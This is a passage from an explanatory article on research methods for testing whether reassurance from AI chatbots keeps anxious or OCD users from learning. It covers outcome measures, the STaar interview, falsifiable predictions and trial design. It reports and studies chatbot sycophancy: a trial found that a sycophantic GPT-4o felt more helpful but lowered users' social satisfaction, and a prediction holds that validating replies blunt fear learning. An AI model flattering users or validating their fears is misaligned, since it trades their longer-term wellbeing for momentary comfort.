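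People who stop asking may therefore have recovered, or they may be dissatisfied. According to *Reconceptualizing negative endoscopy as a positive contextual indicator*, relief after a normal endoscopy often fades within weeks if the symptoms remain unexplained, and patients who feel dismissed look for another specialist. The first clinic would see only that they had stopped coming. Assistant B's fall from ten episodes to three could be just as misleading. If its average user was also taking nine worries a week to a search engine by the end, the total would be 12, the same as with A.

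### What to measure instead

No single measure can rule out every misleading explanation, so a good study would combine several.

| Measure | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the next reassurance episode | Whether relief lasts | The person may be asking elsewhere, or having a quiet week |
| Approach to avoided situations | Whether they now do what they feared | They may be relying on a hidden precaution |
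| Belief in the feared outcome, before and after | Whether they have learned that it is unlikely | They may say what the researcher wants to hear |
| Unaided performance | Whether they still have the skill | Someone can perform well and still be afraid |
| Confidence in their own judgement | Doubt that persists despite good work | Confidence may depend on having the assistant open |
| Distress when the tool is unavailable | Whether they rely on it for protection | They may have a deadline, or a disability that makes it necessary |
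| Symptom scales | Whether a disorder is improving | They can miss a narrow fear such as Ruth's |
| Daily functioning | Whether work, sleep or relationships suffer | The assistant may be keeping things going |

The most direct way to test whether help prevents learning is to ask users what they expect to happen without it. Suppose Ruth starts out thinking an unchecked email has a 70% chance of causing a complaint. After a month with assistant A, she might still say 65% for an unchecked email but only 5% for one that A has approved. A researcher who asked only about approved emails would wrongly conclude that her fear had almost gone.

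Confidence ratings could also mislead, depending on when they are taken. Hailey came to trust her own judgement less, but Armstrong reports that she felt more confident in the short term when she used ChatGPT. A questionnaire she filled in with ChatGPT open might have recorded an improvement.

Researchers can also observe what people do when they lose the tool, instead of asking how they feel. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Some may only have been polite, and many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. A more useful test for Ruth would be to let her choose between sending a routine email now and waiting ten minutes for a check. If she often waited when she had nothing to gain, that would suggest she needed the check for protection.

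Standard questionnaires show whether a clinical problem is changing. *Virtual reality based attentional bias modification training for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder* used the ten-item Yale-Brown Obsessive Compulsive Scale, which measures the severity of obsessions and compulsions. That scale would suit a trial of people with OCD but could miss Ruth's problem. The 12-item Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale in *Relationships between different components of intolerance of uncertainty* is closer to her problem, but it measures a general tendency rather than what she expects to happen after she presses send.

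Questionnaires about reassurance may also need new wording. *Excessive reassurance-seeking and anxiety among Chinese new urban older adults* used a four-item scale with a sample question about seeking reassurance from "the people you feel close to". If Ruth stopped asking her husband and asked a chatbot instead, her score could fall even if she sought reassurance just as often.

Trials of chatbots for mental health have mostly focused on symptoms. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations in problems such as depression and anxiety. The true average could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.59. The reviewers recommend also studying other outcomes.

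### An interview about what AI use is for

Zaboski and colleagues call the interview they are developing the Structured Transdiagnostic Assessment of AI Relationships, or STaar. It covers five domains:

- **Emotional reliance:** using AI to express feelings or calm them
- **Reassurance and checking:** using it to settle doubts or prevent a feared outcome
- **Anthropomorphic attribution:** believing that it has a mind or feelings
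- **Epistemic trust:** treating its answers as authoritative, even when a doctor disagrees
- **Displacement:** giving up other things for it, such as seeing people or attempting tasks alone

The clinician rates four items from 0 to 4 in each of five domains and averages them. The team does not add up the five averages, because very different problems could produce the same total. The clinician separately rates benefit, how far AI interferes with the patient's life, and whether the patient hides their use. Other questions cover suicidal thoughts and intrusive thoughts of harm.

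The clinician doesn't score overall use, so a programmer who works with AI all day could score close to zero in every domain, while Ruth could score high on reassurance despite using it for only a few minutes. However, one reassurance item measures how much time the habit takes, so that score still partly depends on the amount of use.

STaar is not yet validated. We don't know whether two clinicians would give the same patient similar scores, or whether the five domains are distinct. The team expects some overlap, such as between emotional reliance and displacement, and says it should merge domains that its current study cannot separate.

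Researchers already have a much quicker option, the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* describes it as eight self-report questions, answered on a seven-point scale, about excessive trust, compulsive use and difficulty functioning without a chatbot. The answers produce one score, which has no clinical cut-off.

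A short scale is practical for a survey of thousands, but someone who believes everything a chatbot says could get the same score as someone who trusts none of its answers and keeps asking. Measuring time spent doesn't solve this problem. Shen and colleagues used the same scale and also asked about daily use, with "under 30 minutes" as the lowest option. If Ruth made 12 one-minute checks a week, she would be in that group.

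### Six predictions that could fail

Zaboski's team turn their theory into six predictions and say what result would count against each one.

| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The urge to ask returns sooner after reassurance from a chatbot than from a person | Compare similar episodes in the same person's daily life | The next episode comes no sooner after a chatbot's answer |
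| 2. Speed, certainty, close fit and repeatability cause the effect, whoever answers | Vary these properties while delivering every answer through the same channel | Varying them makes no graded difference, or the source still matters once they are equal |
| 3. Sycophantic replies reduce expectancy violation | Give people a validating or non-committal reply between their prediction and the outcome of an exposure task | Expectancy violation and the change in perceived threat are similar after either reply |
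| 4. Cutting AI reassurance helps about as much as cutting family accommodation | Randomly add limits on AI use to ERP for patients who often seek reassurance from AI | Patients do no better than with ERP alone |
| 5. AI use explains differences in ERP results that adherence to treatment does not | Track reassurance episodes and symptoms weekly during ERP | The link disappears after allowing for homework and effort in sessions |
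| 6. The function of AI use predicts ERP results better than its frequency | Compare the five STaar scores with numbers of queries and length of sessions | Frequency predicts results at least as well |

The third prediction comes closest to the claim that reassurance prevents learning. Suppose Ruth predicts that a blunt email will bring a complaint. Before the supplier replies, an assistant either agrees that her worry is sensible or stays non-committal. The supplier then sends a friendly reply, and the researchers measure how surprised she is and how dangerous such emails now seem to her. They would also need to test her a week later without the assistant, because fear at the end of an exposure session poorly predicts fear at follow-up. This experiment would show whether validating someone's fear interferes with learning, but testing plain, accurate reassurance would require another group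 told "Your email is polite".

If the first of the other tests found no difference between chatbots and people, both kinds of reassurance might still be equally harmful. The second delivers all the answers through one channel, so it can't show whether the source matters. To test that, the researchers would need a person and a chatbot to give matching answers.

The fourth test has no group that cuts family accommodation, so it can't show whether the benefits are comparable. If it finds no extra benefit, that might only be because ERP already teaches patients to stop seeking reassurance from anyone. The sixth test compares five STaar scores with two measures of frequency. Five scores can fit one set of patients better than two by chance, so the researchers would need to check the result in a new group.

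### Studies that could separate cause from effect

Random assignment is the best way to find out what different replies do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers took some measurements after each conversation, some weekly, and others before and after the study.

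After each conversation, people with the sycophantic version found it more helpful and felt better understood. But over the three weeks, they reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A trial that relied on those choices and the ratings after each conversation would have missed the possible effect on social satisfaction.

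A similar trial could compare A's replies with B's and measure what people expect to happen when they act without help. It would also need a withdrawal test, in which everyone tries the task they fear without the assistant. For example, Ruth might have to send three routine emails alone. The researchers should repeat the test after returning the assistant to see whether the fear returns too, as it did in Vervliet and Indekeu's experiment.

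Daily sampling can show what happens between tests. Ruth might answer questions on her phone several times a day about whether she has sought reassurance, from whom, how anxious she felt and how strong her urge is now. Her answers would show whether she had switched to her husband or a search engine. But frequent questions may make her think about the worry more, or make her notice the habit and cut back. People may also turn to a chatbot when their urge is strongest. The urge could then return sooner because it was stronger to begin with, so researchers need to match episodes for distress.

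For people with OCD, researchers could add limits on AI use to standard ERP, as in the fourth prediction. Researchers running ordinary ERP trials should also ask patients about their AI use. A treatment may look ineffective because patients consult a chatbot after each exposure, or effective because a chatbot gives them useful help. Zaboski and colleagues recommend recording which product and version each patient uses, any switch between products, any model updates, and what the patient uses AI for at the start.

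### When severity distorts the result

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but they can't easily separate the effect of AI from the severity of the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Reassurance Seeking in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a survey by Smith, asks US adults about AI reassurance, OCD symptoms and daily functioning in a single session of 25 to 35 minutes. It may show whether people with worse OCD ask AI for more reassurance, but not whether the worse symptoms or the reassurance seeking came first.

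Following people over time helps, but only if researchers allow for how ill they were at the start. Suppose 100 people have severe anxiety and 100 have mild anxiety. A year later, 60% of the severe group and 20% of the mild group are still struggling, whether or not they used AI for reassurance. If 80 of the severe group and 20 of the mild group used it, 52 of the 100 users are struggling, compared with 28 of the 100 non-users. AI looks harmful only because severely anxious people were more likely to use it. Comparing users and non-users who were equally anxious at the start removes the difference.

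Adjusting for AI use during a treatment trial can give the wrong answer. Suppose that ERP alone lowers patients' Yale-Brown scores by 8 points, while ERP with limits on AI lowers them by 12, and that the extra 4 points come entirely from patients seeking less reassurance. If the researchers compare only patients who ended up with the same number of reassurance episodes, they remove the change that produced the benefit. The extra 4 points could disappear, making the limits look useless even though they helped.

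The comparison could also be unfair because patients who cut back without being asked may have been less ill or more determined than those who needed the limits. Zaboski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide what they want to know before choosing a method. Researchers can adjust for AI use measured before treatment as they would for age or initial severity. They can find the total effect of adding limits by comparing the groups as originally assigned. They need a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the benefit came from using AI less.

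For studies of patients whose treatment and AI use keep influencing each other, Zaboski's team recommend methods such as marginal structural models, which give more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely given their history. These methods still depend on having measured the important differences between patients.

### Consent, safety and product logs

A trial of reassurance would give some anxious people replies that the researchers suspect are harmful. That is easier to justify if the replies resemble what people already get from chatbots, and if the trial doesn't encourage them to ask more often. People who receive less reassurance may become distressed, so the researchers need to warn participants beforehand and let them leave freely. Every version of the assistant should give the same emergency advice. The researchers could tell Ruth that reply styles differ without revealing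 which one they expect to help, then explain fully at the end.

Privacy can conflict with safety. Smith's survey removes identifying details, so the researcher can't contact someone who reports suicidal thoughts. Instead, the survey shows where to get help. Collecting answers every day would give researchers more chances to notice that someone was in danger, but they could act only if they read the answers promptly and knew how to reach the person.

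Before releasing an update, OpenAI already tests it on a small number of users and looks at ratings, preferences and patterns of use. It could also measure how soon people return with the same worry, how often they reword it, and whether either changes with a new model. Companies' logs contain the exact wording and time of each answer, which people are unlikely to remember accurately.

Sharma and colleagues show that a company can study sensitive patterns without researchers reading the original conversations. Using automated analysis, they found heavy users of Claude who were distressed about message limits or losing a conversation. But Anthropic would have to link Ruth's conversations over several weeks to find out whether her doubt came back, and that should require her consent.

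Even linked logs would not show whether Ruth sent the email, what she expected to happen, or whether she asked her husband as well. Volunteers could supply those details in a short weekly questionnaire and try an occasional task without the assistant. If Ruth's requests fell from ten a week to three, the researchers could then check whether she was sending more emails alone or had found someone else to ask.
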